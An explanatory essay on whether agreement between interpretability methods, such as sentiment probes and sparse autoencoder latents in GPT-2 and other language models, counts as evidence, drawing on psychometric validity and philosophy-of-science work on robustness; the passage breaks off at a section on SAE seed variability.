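# Validating interpretability methods by agreement with earlier probing and attribution results

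## Probes, attribution methods and sparse autoencoders

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network represents internally and how it turns an input into an output. A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector, for each token at each layer. The entries in this vector have no predefined meaning. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which researchers still use because analyzing it takes little compute, the vector has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the activation after layer seven is the token's starting vector plus whatever the first seven layers have contributed through attention heads (which move information between tokens) and MLP blocks (which transform it at a single token). Researchers call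 this running sum the residual stream.

Researchers use several families of tools to interpret such vectors, and new ones appear every year. They very often test whether a new tool interprets the vectors correctly by checking that it recovers something an older tool already found. The value of this check depends on what the tools do, and they do quite different things.

Researchers can use probes, attribution methods or sparse autoencoders to investigate whether a language model internally represents that a film review is positive. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied this question in GPT-2 small and in Pythia, a family of open models. They generated prompts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", which a model tends to continue with a word like "great", and negative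 counterparts with words like "horrible" and "hated".

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a model's activations to predict a labelled property. The model itself stays frozen. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared their probes to thermometers that take the temperature at many places at once. For a yes-or-no property like positive sentiment, the usual probe is a logistic regression:

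P(positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

In this formula, h is the activation vector, w is a vector with one weight per entry of h, w·h is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the predicted probabilities match the labels. Since h enters the formula only through w·h, the probe amounts to a single direction in activation space, and the predicted probability of the positive label rises as h extends further along w.

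Training a probe requires labelled examples. Tigges and colleagues already had labels because they drew the adjectives from a fixed pool of 85 and knew which ones were positive. For real text, people must add the labels, as they did for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a set of 10,662 one-sentence film reviews. A probe can therefore detect only properties that someone has already thought to label. The second limit, which Belinkov (2021) treats as the main one in *Probing Classifiers*, is that the model and the probe learn separately, so a probe's success shows that the information is present in the activation but not whether the model uses it. A model could carry the length of a review to its last layer without any output depending on it, and a probe for length would still score well.

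### Attribution, patching and circuits

An attribution method scores how much each input or internal component contributed to an output. In the sentiment example, the output might be the logit difference, which is the model's raw score (logit) for "great" minus its logit for "terrible". Gradient times input multiplies each input number by the slope of the output with respect to that number, to estimate roughly how much the output would fall if the number were zero. The slope at one point can mislead when the output curve has flattened out. Integrated gradients therefore averages the slope along a straight line from a neutral baseline input to the real one, then multiplies the average by the total change in the input. The resulting scores add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. On the prompt above, "incredible" and "enjoyed" would probably account for most of the total score.

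Activation patching intervenes in the model. The researcher runs the model on "This movie was great" and stores the activations, then runs it on "This movie was terrible" while replacing one activation with its stored counterpart. If the output becomes more positive, that activation carried information that the output depends on. A narrower version replaces only the part of the activation along one chosen direction, so researchers can use it to test a probe.

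Tigges and colleagues intervened on a sentiment direction found by logistic regression in a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Swapping the component along this direction, at the best layer, reversed the predicted sentiment in 86.4% of the template prompts, while a random direction reversed none. On real reviews from the Treebank, the same direction reversed 16.8%, compared with 53.5% for a direction trained specifically to change the output under patching. So the probe had found something the model uses, at least on the templates, but the results don't justify treating its direction as the model's only representation of sentiment.

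Researchers can patch one component after another to assemble a circuit, a set of model components said to carry out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. The circuit that Tigges and colleagues describe for the film-review task in GPT-2 small has nine attention heads. Some copy sentiment from the adjective and the verb to the last occurrence of the word "movie". Others carry it from all three words to the final position, where the model produces its next token.

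An explanation is faithful to the degree that it describes what the model actually computes, and plausible if it seems reasonable to people. In the film-review task, heads at the final position attend directly to "incredible" and "enjoyed", but patching also revealed an indirect route through "movie". An account of the direct route alone, which is the obvious guess, would have been plausible but only partly faithful.

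### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. The idea behind it is that a network represents more properties than its vectors have entries, by giving each property its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works as long as only a few of the properties are present at a time. If that is right, every activation is approximately a sum of a few directions from a very long list, and one could try to learn the list from activations alone. An SAE does this with two maps and a loss:

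Encoder: z = ReLU(E h + b)

Decoder: ĥ = D z + c

Loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + |z₃| + …)

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The vector z is much longer than h. For instance, in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made z 32 times as long as h, which gave 73,728 entries for Google's Gemma-2-2B model. Each entry is a latent, a learned unit with an activation (its value in z) and a direction (its column in D). All the directions together are called the dictionary.

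The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent. Minimizing the average loss over millions of activations therefore leaves most latents at zero on any one input. Designers usually fix the columns of D at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the columns to compensate, without making z any sparser.

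A toy case with invented numbers makes this concrete. Suppose activations have four entries, the dictionary has eight latents, and the end of a positive review produces h = (1.3, 1.9, 1.6, 0.4). The encoder row for one latent is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) with a constant of −0.3, which gives 0.78 + 1.52 − 0.3 = 2.0, so that latent is active. A latent with the opposite weights comes out negative, and ReLU sets it to zero. Say three of the eight end up active:

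| Latent, as a person might label it | Activation | Direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive sentiment | 2.0 | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (1.2, 1.6, 0, 0) |
| film review | 1.5 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1.5, 0) |
| past tense | 0.5 | (0, 0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0.3, 0, 0.4) |
| Sum (ĥ, with c = 0) | | | (1.2, 1.9, 1.5, 0.4) |

The reconstruction is off by 0.1 in two entries, so the squared error is 0.02. The latent activations add up to 4.0, and with λ = 0.01 the penalty is 0.04, for a loss of 0.06. Switching off the "past tense" latent would raise the squared error to 0.27 and save only 0.005 in penalty, so training favors keeping it. But with λ above 0.5, and the other two latents unchanged, dropping it lowers the loss. Whether the latent contributes to the reconstruction therefore depends partly on the λ the researcher chose. The labels in the first column also come from outside the SAE,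 which produces only numbers. A person or another language model looks at the texts on which a latent is most active and proposes a description.

The penalty has an awkward side effect. It rewards smaller activations even for latents that ought to be active, so their values come out too low. Much of the later design work replaces this penalty or changes which latents may be active. Five names recur in the literature:

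| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Nothing: this is the original recipe given above. |
| TopK | Removes the penalty, keeps the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, k per input on average, so that one input can use more latents than another. |
| JumpReLU | Gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it through unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents instead of their size. |
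| Matryoshka | Trains nested dictionaries: a short initial stretch of the latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, then a longer stretch, and so on up to the whole. |

These types of SAE overlap. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes how researchers convert a BatchTopK SAE into a JumpReLU SAE after training, using a single threshold for all latents, so that the result for one text no longer depends on the other texts in its batch. Matryoshka is a training objective that can be combined with the other rules, and *Mind the Tail* (2026) pairs it with each of ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK.

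Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, in which a specific latent activates in place of a general one. For example, a latent for the word "great" might activate instead of the latent for positive sentiment, leaving the general latent at zero on some of the most positive reviews. In the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report that Matryoshka training cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05 on a test with the first letters of words in Gemma-2-2B, but lowered explained variance by two percentage points. They also report that it did no better than the other designs on models of board games, where the experimenters knew the right answer. An improvement on one measure of SAE quality therefore need not appear on another.

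A feature is a property that the model itself represents. Barez and colleagues use the word only when a structure in the activations predicts the presence of a concept and there is evidence that the structure causally affects what the model does. A latent is a unit of the SAE, and it may capture a feature, part of one, a blend of several, or nothing the model uses. Many papers call both "features", which assumes that latents correspond to properties the model represents. The size of a dictionary also doesn't show how many features it captures. Shi and colleagues note that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in one dictionary for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active.

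### No list of features to check against

For sentiment, the older methods largely agreed with one another. Tigges and colleagues derived a sentiment direction in five ways, including a logistic probe and the difference between the average positive and average negative activations. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the cosine similarity between any two of these directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Their similarity to a random direction was at most 0.02. The researchers took this agreement as a sign that all five were noisy approximations of the same direction.

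Three years later, this natural inference looks right but incomplete. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) wrote positive and negative versions of 221 events for four tones and four audiences, and compared the activations in Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. They found a clear shared sentiment direction, which had a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 with the average positive–negative difference on unseen events. In individual pairs, however, removing that direction left 83% to 91% of the length of the difference. Some of the remainder presumably comes from the two versions using different words, but part of it varied reliably with tone and audience. Five methods can therefore agree on a real sentiment direction and still miss most of the difference in activations between a negative and a positive review.

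No one could check either result against the true features, because no one has a list of the features of a real language model. This is a problem for every method described above, but especially for SAEs. Researchers can at least check a probe's predictions against labels, whereas an SAE produces tens of thousands of latents with no labels at all. Korznikov and colleagues argue that without known true features, it is hard to determine whether an SAE has recovered anything meaningful. Some researchers respond by building artificial cases in which they know the true features. For a real model, the closest substitute is usually an earlier finding. For example, someone with a new SAE might train a sentiment probe on the same activations and check whether some latent is active on the same reviews, or look up a published circuit and check whether some latent is in the same place.

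## Why agreement between methods would be evidence

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on GPT-2 small and finds a latent that is active on positive film reviews and inactive on negative ones. A sentiment probe that somebody else trained a few years earlier sorts the same reviews in almost the same way. The researcher concludes that the latent tracks the model's own representation of sentiment, and on the strength of that begins to trust the SAE's other latents, including those for which nobody has a probe. In this example the SAE is the new method, the one whose trustworthiness is in question, and the probe's finding is the reference result, the earlier finding that serves as the standard. The researcher's conclusion rests on five premises:

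1. The reference result is true of the model.
2. A method that found nothing real would be unlikely to agree with the reference result.
3. The two methods do not share errors.
4. Success on known cases carries over to unknown ones.
5. The version of the method that researchers checked is the version in use.

None of these four premises is safe to assume, though none is absurd. If the probe was wrong about the model, an SAE that agrees with it is also wrong. If a dictionary of tens of thousands of latents would contain a match for the probe by chance, the match means little. Researchers therefore compare against null baselines, which are versions of the method with the learned part randomized. Sentiment is an obvious thing to look for, so an SAE that captures it may still do badly on properties that nobody has thought to label. The researcher may also retrain the SAE with a different sparsity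 penalty after the check, and the result may not hold for the new SAE. Later sections test these premises. This section is about shared errors, which determine whether two methods that agree provide two pieces of evidence or only one.

### What agreement does to a probability

Take the hypothesis that a latent tracks a real feature, and give it a probability of 0.3 before anyone compares the latent with a probe. Suppose the two agree with probability 0.8 if the latent does track the feature and 0.2 if it doesn't. These numbers are invented, but Bayes' theorem then fixes how far agreement should move the researcher:

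P(feature | agreement) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Of 1,000 such latents, 300 track the feature, and 240 of those agree with the probe. Of the 700 that don't track it, 140 also agree. So 240 of the 380 latents that agree with the probe track the feature. Agreement multiplies the odds that a latent tracks the feature by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. This raises the odds from 3:7 to 12:7.

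Now suppose that the positive reviews in the sample contain far more exclamation marks than the negative ones, and that both the latent and the probe respond to exclamation marks. They will agree even though neither tracks sentiment. Let s be the chance that an error of this kind makes a latent agree with the probe when it doesn't track the feature. In the remaining cases it agrees at the old rate of 0.2, so the overall chance of agreement without a feature is s + 0.2(1 − s). With everything else held fixed:

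| s | Chance of agreement without a feature | Probability of a feature after agreement | Probability of a feature after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the methods share an error in half of the cases, the posterior falls to about 0.36, barely above the prior. At s = 0.75, agreement is equally likely with or without a feature, so it provides no evidence.

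A possible shared error weakens the evidence from disagreement less than the evidence from agreement. With s at 0.5, the probability for a latent that fails to match the probe still drops from 0.30 to 0.18, because a match was likely and didn't occur. So a researcher who can't rule out a shared error can use the comparison to reject latents with more confidence than to accept them.

Researchers don't know the value of s in advance, but two older literatures, one in psychology and one in the philosophy of science, are largely about how to find out whether it is small.

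### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists ran into this problem with personality tests, since there is no way to look up how honest a person is. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, asked test designers for two kinds of evidence. Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring the same trait give correlated results. Discriminant validity means that measures of different traits don't correlate too highly. Psychologists had long asked for convergent validity, but discriminant validity matters just as much, because every score reflects both the trait and the procedure used to measure it. Edward Thorndike had noticed in 1920 that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he attributed to the way people give ratings.

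Campbell and Fiske separate the effect of the trait from the effect of the method by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and recording every correlation. The table below takes its numbers from part of their hypothetical example but relabels the abstract traits as positive sentiment and past tense, and the methods as a probe and an SAE latent. Each correlation is over the same set of texts.

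| | Probe, sentiment | Probe, past tense | Latent, sentiment | Latent, past tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, sentiment | (0.89) | | | |
| Probe, past tense | 0.51 | (0.89) | | |
| Latent, sentiment | 0.57 | 0.22 | (0.93) | |
| Latent, past tense | 0.22 | 0.57 | 0.68 | (0.94) |

The values in brackets are repeatabilities, the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. The two correlations of 0.57, each between a probe and a latent for the same property, are the evidence of convergence. Campbell and Fiske require these to be clearly above zero. They should also exceed the 0.22 correlation between a probe for one property and a latent for the other, and they do.

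A stricter requirement is that correlations between methods for the same property exceed the correlations between different properties under a single method. The correlation between the two probes, 0.51, is low enough, but the correlation between the two latents, 0.68, is too high. The sentiment latent correlates more strongly with the past-tense latent than with the sentiment probe, which could happen if both latents tended to be larger on longer texts. Campbell and Fiske thought that such failures were typical of research on individual differences. They also wanted the traits to relate to one another in the same pattern under every method, which can be checked only with at least three traits.

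Real data could look much worse. In a 1934 study by Kelley and Krey, schoolchildren rated one another's courtesy and honesty and took a word-association test meant to measure the same traits. The peer ratings were repeatable, at 0.82 for courtesy and 0.80 for honesty. But the courtesy ratings correlated at 0.74 with the honesty ratings and at only 0.13 with courtesy on the association test. The ratings had mostly measured something like whether the other children liked someone.

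Campbell and Fiske complained that most published studies reported only fragments of a multitrait-multimethod matrix, often a single correlation between two methods for one trait. Comparing one latent with one probe also gives only a fragment.

They also treated independence as a matter of degree. Repeatability, the agreement of a method with a near-copy of itself, is at one end, and agreement between methods that are as different as possible is at the other. Two SAEs that differ only in their random seed are at the repeatability end. A probe and a latent that read the same layer are somewhere in the middle, probably closer to the repeatability end.

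The comparison still works when the methods overlap. If a probe and an SAE share an error that affects all properties alike, the error raises every correlation between them, the 0.22s as well as the 0.57s, so the gap remains. Exclamation marks, though, correlate with sentiment but not with past tense, so they would raise the 0.57 for sentiment but not the 0.22s. Only a matrix that included exclamation marks as a separate property would reveal this, so the method catches such confounders only if someone has thought of them.

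Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied the same reasoning to language models in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they could separate the effect of a shared concept from the effect of a shared score format, such as multiple choice or a grade from another language model. Format predicted agreement between benchmarks more strongly than concept did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a model graded the benchmark, the coefficient for concept fell to −0.058.

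A common cause can also lie in the models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the general ability statisticians extract from benchmark scores is often just a proxy for model size. Two benchmarks can agree because bigger models do better on both, regardless of what each was meant to measure.

Desai and colleagues could not follow the traditional recipe, which compares a new instrument with one that researchers have already validated, because few if any benchmarks meet that description. They compared groups of benchmarks with groups instead. Interpretability researchers are in a similar position, and Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems*, propose a version of the two-sided test for them. Write X(z) for one method's explanation of a case z, meaning an input with its output, and Y(z) for another method's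 explanation, translated into the same form. With d as a distance between explanations and d′ as a distance between cases, they require that

d(X(z), Y(z)) < ε, and that d(X(z), Y(z′)) > ε′ whenever d′(z, z′) > γ

So two methods must agree when they explain the same case and differ when they explain sufficiently different cases. The thresholds depend on the context, and a relaxed version of the test allows occasional exceptions, since two different inputs should sometimes get the same explanation. Schuster and Boge also want each method to pass both parts of this test on its own before anyone compares it with another.

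Some well-known interpretability methods fail validation tests. For one image classifier, heat maps of the important pixels looked almost the same for two completely different predictions. But the studies behind this evidence show only that failing these tests is a bad sign. Nobody has yet measured how strongly passing them correlates with being right.

### Robustness across instruments

Philosophers of science call this inference robustness. *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes a long tradition of using several methods to "triangulate" on one phenomenon. In the textbook case, from the early twentieth century, the physicist Jean Perrin argued that atoms exist on the grounds that thirteen ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard quantity of a substance) gave similar answers.

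Ian Hacking made the same argument about microscopes in 1983. He reasoned that if different kinds of microscope show the same structure in a cell, the structure is unlikely to be an artifact, because the instruments rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* sets out a calculation by Wimsatt. If each of n methods misleads with probability p, and their errors are independent, the probability that all of them mislead is pⁿ. Three methods that are each wrong 20% of the time would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time. But this holds only if the errors are independent. Three attribution methods that compute nearly the same quantity will go wrong together, so the probability that all of them are wrong stays near 20%, however many more such methods one adds.

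Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, who worked out the formal theory of independent reliability in the early 2000s, use witnesses to make the point. Imagine a witness who knows the truth with probability 0.6 and otherwise tosses a coin. If the true answer is yes, the witness says yes with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If it is no, the witness says yes with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. These are the figures from the worked example, so one such witness moves a probability of 0.3 to 0.63. A few variations show what a further yes is worth:

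| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability, starting from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| One witness says yes | 4 | 0.63 |
| A second witness repeats what the first one said | 4 | 0.63 |
| One witness says yes to two questions that both turn on the hypothesis, tossing a fresh coin each time if ignorant | 7 | 0.75 |
| Two independent witnesses say yes | 16 | 0.87 |

An SAE passing two checks is weaker evidence than two independent methods agreeing, because whatever makes the SAE unreliable on one check may also affect the other.

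How can anyone tell that instruments are independent? Hacking looked at the physics. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, argue that this is not enough. They distinguish ontic independence, where lines of evidence rely on different materials, assumptions or theories, from conditional probabilistic independence. The latter holds if, once we fix whether the hypothesis is true, learning one result tells us nothing about the other:

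P(E₁ and E₂ | H) = P(E₁ | H) × P(E₂ | H), and likewise if H is false

One can multiply the likelihood ratios, as with the two independent witnesses, only when this condition holds. Evidence that is independent in the ontic sense need not meet it, and Stegenga and Menon show that two such results can even support a hypothesis less together than either does alone.

Two results can each favor a hypothesis but together count against it, as perfectly matching alibis do. In an example with invented numbers, each result has probability 0.5 if the hypothesis is true and 0.4 if it is false, so each slightly favors it. Both occur together with probability 0.1 if it is true and 0.3 if it is false, so the pair counts against it three to one.

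The mesosome is a cautionary example of agreement between methods. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists saw what looked like a new structure inside bacteria. They saw it under electron and light microscopes, after fixing the samples in several ways, and apparently in living cells with a special stain. Biochemists purified it and spent years looking for its function. Most biologists now think it was an artifact of sample preparation.

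The microscopes relied on different physics, but the samples were prepared the same way. Historians still argue over how well the evidence agreed at the time, and one of them, Nicolas Rasmussen, holds that biologists explained away the results that didn't fit. If he is right, the case also shows the danger of reporting agreement selectively.

Stegenga and Menon allow methods to share some assumptions, since requiring them to share none would be impractical. A shared assumption is a problem to the extent that it might be false. Two microscopes can safely both depend on wave optics, because wave optics is about as certain as anything in science. A probe and an SAE can likewise share linear algebra, but their shared assumption that features are directions is riskier because it is more likely to be false.

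### Objections, and a different account of diversity

In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) argues that scientists often can't know whether their techniques are independent. One reason, which he takes from William Bechtel, is that scientists tend to calibrate a new technique against existing ones, so agreement between them is partly built in. The same problem arises with SAEs if designers choose the sparsity penalty or dictionary size by how well the latents match existing probes, because a later match with those probes would result from these choices. Designers can avoid this by holding back some reference results until the design is final.

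Stegenga's main objection is that evidence from several methods usually conflicts. In his example, experts disagreed about how influenza spreads. Clinicians, who rarely catch it from patients without close contact, thought it spread by touch and large droplets. Virologists and occupational health experts thought it could also travel through the air, and pointed to mathematical models, animal experiments and an outbreak on a grounded airplane. Stegenga writes that robustness is "worse than useless" in cases like this, where using more methods led to more disagreement and looking for agreement between them didn't help anyone decide which answer to believe.

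*Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022) replies with cases from clinical research, defending robustness as an aim that guides inquiry even while the results conflict.

Stegenga seems right that a rule for interpreting agreement between methods doesn't help with weighing disagreement. But he grants that agreement between independent techniques is valuable when it occurs, so his argument is mostly about how often it does. For interpretability, this suggests that a paper reporting the three probes an SAE matched should also report the ones it didn't.

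Schupbach objects instead that independence is the wrong requirement. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water. He tried other pollens, then inorganic particles, including a fragment of the Sphinx, and the motion persisted. Later researchers varied the liquid, the container and the lighting. Perrin eventually cited this series of experiments as evidence that the motion comes from within the fluid.

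Yet these experiments were far from independent. Any two had almost everything in common, so a fault in one would usually have been a fault in the other. They were persuasive because each change ruled out a rival explanation. Testing other pollens ruled out the peculiar shape of the first one as the cause, and testing mineral dust ruled out a vital force in living matter.

On Schupbach's account, a new way of detecting a result adds useful diversity if the favored hypothesis would explain well why the result appears again, while some surviving rival would explain well why it didn't. How much the two methods differ otherwise hardly matters. This standard is much more usable than full independence, which is unattainable for methods applied to a single neural network. *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021) argues that even for agreement among theoretical models, the kind of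 independence that a leading defense of robustness relies on is unfeasible. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account in that setting.

The account also fits the Bayesian example. Exclamation marks could explain why the latent and the probe agree, and a test on reviews without them would rule out that explanation. If this lowered s from 0.5 to 0.25, the probability of the hypothesis after agreement on the new test would be 0.46 instead of 0.36. The account's weakness is that researchers can only eliminate rival explanations that somebody has listed.

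### What a probe and an SAE have in common

A probe and an SAE have at least four things in common despite looking very different, and each of these is an alternative explanation for their agreement.

The probe's score and the latent's activation are usually computed from the same activations, so they can agree perfectly about information that the model never uses. Apart from their constants, both also scale with the length of the activation vector. If positive reviews happen to produce longer vectors, the two may rise together for that reason alone.

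Rescaling all vectors to the same length removes this rival explanation. Moving to a neighboring layer is of limited help because the residual stream carries most of its contents forward. A more thorough remedy is to change the vector instead of comparing two readings of it. If activation patching along the latent's direction changes the model's output from "great" to "terrible", the latent has passed a test based on the model's behavior. Researchers can break this dependency more completely than the other three.

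The methods also share text. Their training texts may differ, since SAEs usually train on large general collections and sentiment probes on reviews, but the comparison uses one set of texts, with whatever accidental regularities it contains. Removing this dependency requires texts on which the rival explanation predicts a different result, such as gushing reviews without exclamation marks and angry ones full of them. A new random sample of reviews from the same website would not help, because it would have the same regularities.

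The choice of text matters. The probe direction that Tigges and colleagues tested by patching did far better on template prompts than on real reviews, so a latent that agreed with that probe on templates alone would have been credited with the stronger result.

The dependence on labels is easier to miss because an SAE trains without them. Researchers use labels afterwards to find "the sentiment latent" among tens of thousands, typically by looking for the one that best separates reviews labelled positive from those labelled negative. These are often the same labels that trained the probe. If the annotators took sarcastic praise at face value, the probe will learn to classify it as positive, and the search will favor a latent that does the same. The two will then agree on sarcastic reviews because both reproduce the annotators' error.

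Systematic mistakes by the annotators are a greater worry than random ones because they raise agreement, while random ones mostly lower it. A simple fix is to select the latent with one set of labels, then compare it with the probe on reviews that other people labelled under different instructions, or on sentences written to express a chosen sentiment. This removes the dependence on particular annotators, but it can't help if everyone involved has the same confused idea of what sentiment is.

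The hardest dependency to remove between probes and SAEs is their shared assumption that features are directions. A logistic probe can return only a direction, and the same is true of an SAE latent. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as a working hypothesis of the field. If the model stored the day of the week as a position on a circle, a probe for Monday would find the direction that best separates Monday from the other days. An SAE might well learn a latent for the same direction, in which case the two methods would agree without either showing the circle.

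Williams and colleagues also raise the deeper doubt that there may be no one true list of features. SAEs divide the same activations into more or fewer units depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers usually treat this as an obstacle to finding that list. If no such list exists, "this latent tracks a real feature" is true or false only relative to a purpose, such as predicting the model's behavior or controlling it.

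Replacing the logistic probe with a nonlinear one would only partly help. A nonlinear probe could detect the circle, but a sufficiently powerful one can also compute the answer from other information in the activation, so its success reveals less about what the model represents. Patching is a better check. The researcher replaces the whole activation at one position and counts how often the output changes, then replaces only the component along the agreed direction and counts again. If replacing the whole activation changes the output much more often, the direction is incomplete or the wrong kind of object, and agreement between a linear probe and an SAE might never have revealed this.

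## What it means for two methods to agree

A new method can agree with a reference result in how it ranks texts, which directions it finds, which labels it predicts, which components it selects, or how the model's output changes when a researcher intervenes. Two methods can agree closely on one of these and poorly on another, so a claim of agreement means little unless the paper states how it measured agreement.

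### Five measures

A probe and an SAE latent each give every text a score, so one can ask whether they put the texts in the same order. Kendall's tau goes through all pairs of texts and counts how often the two methods place the same text higher:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. It depends only on order, so a probe's scores and a latent's activations can be compared even though they are on different scales. A latent's activation is zero on most texts, which leaves most pairs of texts tied, so researchers have to choose a version of tau that accounts for ties.

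For directions the usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

An SAE latent has two directions that could be used in this formula, its encoder row and its decoder column. A probe's weight vector has the same function as an encoder row, but some studies compare it only with decoder columns.

For predictions, the simplest measure is accuracy, the share of texts that get the same label from both methods. Accuracy flatters methods that look for something rare. Suppose each of two methods flags 10 texts out of 1,000, with none in common. They still give the same label to 980 texts, so they agree 98% of the time. F1 leaves out the texts that neither method flags:

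F1 = 2 × (texts both flag) / (texts the first flags + texts the second flags)

Here F1 is 0, which is a fairer description.

To compare sets of components, such as the attention heads in two circuits, researchers mostly use the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both sets divided by the number in either. Two lists of ten heads that share eight have a Jaccard index of 8/12, or 0.67.

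To compare effects, a researcher intervenes on the same inputs twice, once based on each method's results, and compares the changes in the model's output. The researcher could report agreement as a correlation between the two sets of changes, or as a count of how often both interventions reverse the model's answer.

### Same predictions, different directions

These measures can give very different results, as a small invented example shows. Six film reviews each produce an activation with two entries, the first tracking sentiment and the second tracking exclamation marks. One method returns the direction (1, 0) and the other returns (0, 1), and both call a review positive if its score is above zero.

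| Review | First method's score | Second method's score | Label from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | positive |
| B | 2 | 3 | positive |
| C | 1 | 2 | positive |
| D | −1 | −2 | negative |
| E | −2 | −1 | negative |
| F | −3 | −3 | negative |

The methods agree on every label, so accuracy and F1 are both 1. They order 12 of the 15 pairs of reviews the same way and 3 the opposite way, so tau is 0.6. The cosine similarity of their directions is 0.

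Now suppose the model's logit difference between "great" and "terrible" is twice the activation's first entry. Replacing review A's value along the first direction with review F's changes the logit difference from 6 to −6. Doing the same along the second direction does not change it. The two methods make identical predictions on the six reviews, but only one has found a direction the model uses. Their labels would differ on a review with the activation (2, −2), perhaps one with warm praice and no exclamation marks, but none of the six reviews is like this.

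Two probes can also have the same direction but assign different labels because their constants differ. Their directions have a cosine similarity of 1, and they rank all texts identically. But if the second probe labels a review positive only when its score is above 1.5, it labels review C negative, and the two probes' labels match on only five of the six reviews.

### The ceiling set by repeatability

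A low score on any of these measures may mean that the methods measure different things, or that one of them is too noisy to agree with any method, or even with its own results when repeated. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman worked out how to separate these two explanations for correlations.

Write a method's score for a text as X = T + e, where T is the average score that the text would get over many reruns and e is the deviation in this particular run. Repeatability, the correlation between two runs, is then the share of the variance of X that comes from T. Write the other method's score as Y = U + f in the same way. If the deviations e and f have nothing to do with each other or with T and U, then

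r(X, Y) = r(T, U) × √(repeatability of X × repeatability of Y)

Since r(T, U) is at most 1, the observed correlation can't be expected to exceed the square root of the product of the two methods' repeatabilities. With repeatabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, this ceiling is √0.45, or about 0.67, so an observed correlation of 0.6 would be close to the maximum. If both repeatabilities were 0.95, the ceiling would be 0.95, and a correlation of 0.6 would be a substantial disagreement.

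The first method can correlate with the steadier method at 0.67, even though two of its own runs correlate at only 0.5. This is because its noise affects both sides of a comparison between its own runs, but only one side of a comparison with the steadier method.

Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling estimates what the correlation would be without noise. In the matrix adapted from Campbell and Fiske, the sentiment probe and the sentiment latent correlated at 0.57, with repeatabilities of 0.89 and 0.93. The ceiling is therefore 0.91 and the corrected correlation is about 0.63, so noise accounts for little of the disagreement.

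The derivation does not hold if the methods share errors, because e and f are then positively correlated. An observed correlation well above the ceiling therefore suggests shared errors, if the sample is large and the repeatabilities are well estimated. The ceiling also does not measure accuracy, since a method that makes the same mistake in every run has perfect repeatability.

Cosine similarity and the Jaccard index have no equally simple formula, but the practical lesson still applies. Researchers can rerun each method and compare its results across runs, using the same measure they will later use to compare the two methods. For SAEs, the results of this check have been discouraging.

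### SAEs with different random seeds

An SAE's weights start as random numbers determined by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of one MLP block in Pythia-160M. The SAEs differed only in their seed. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

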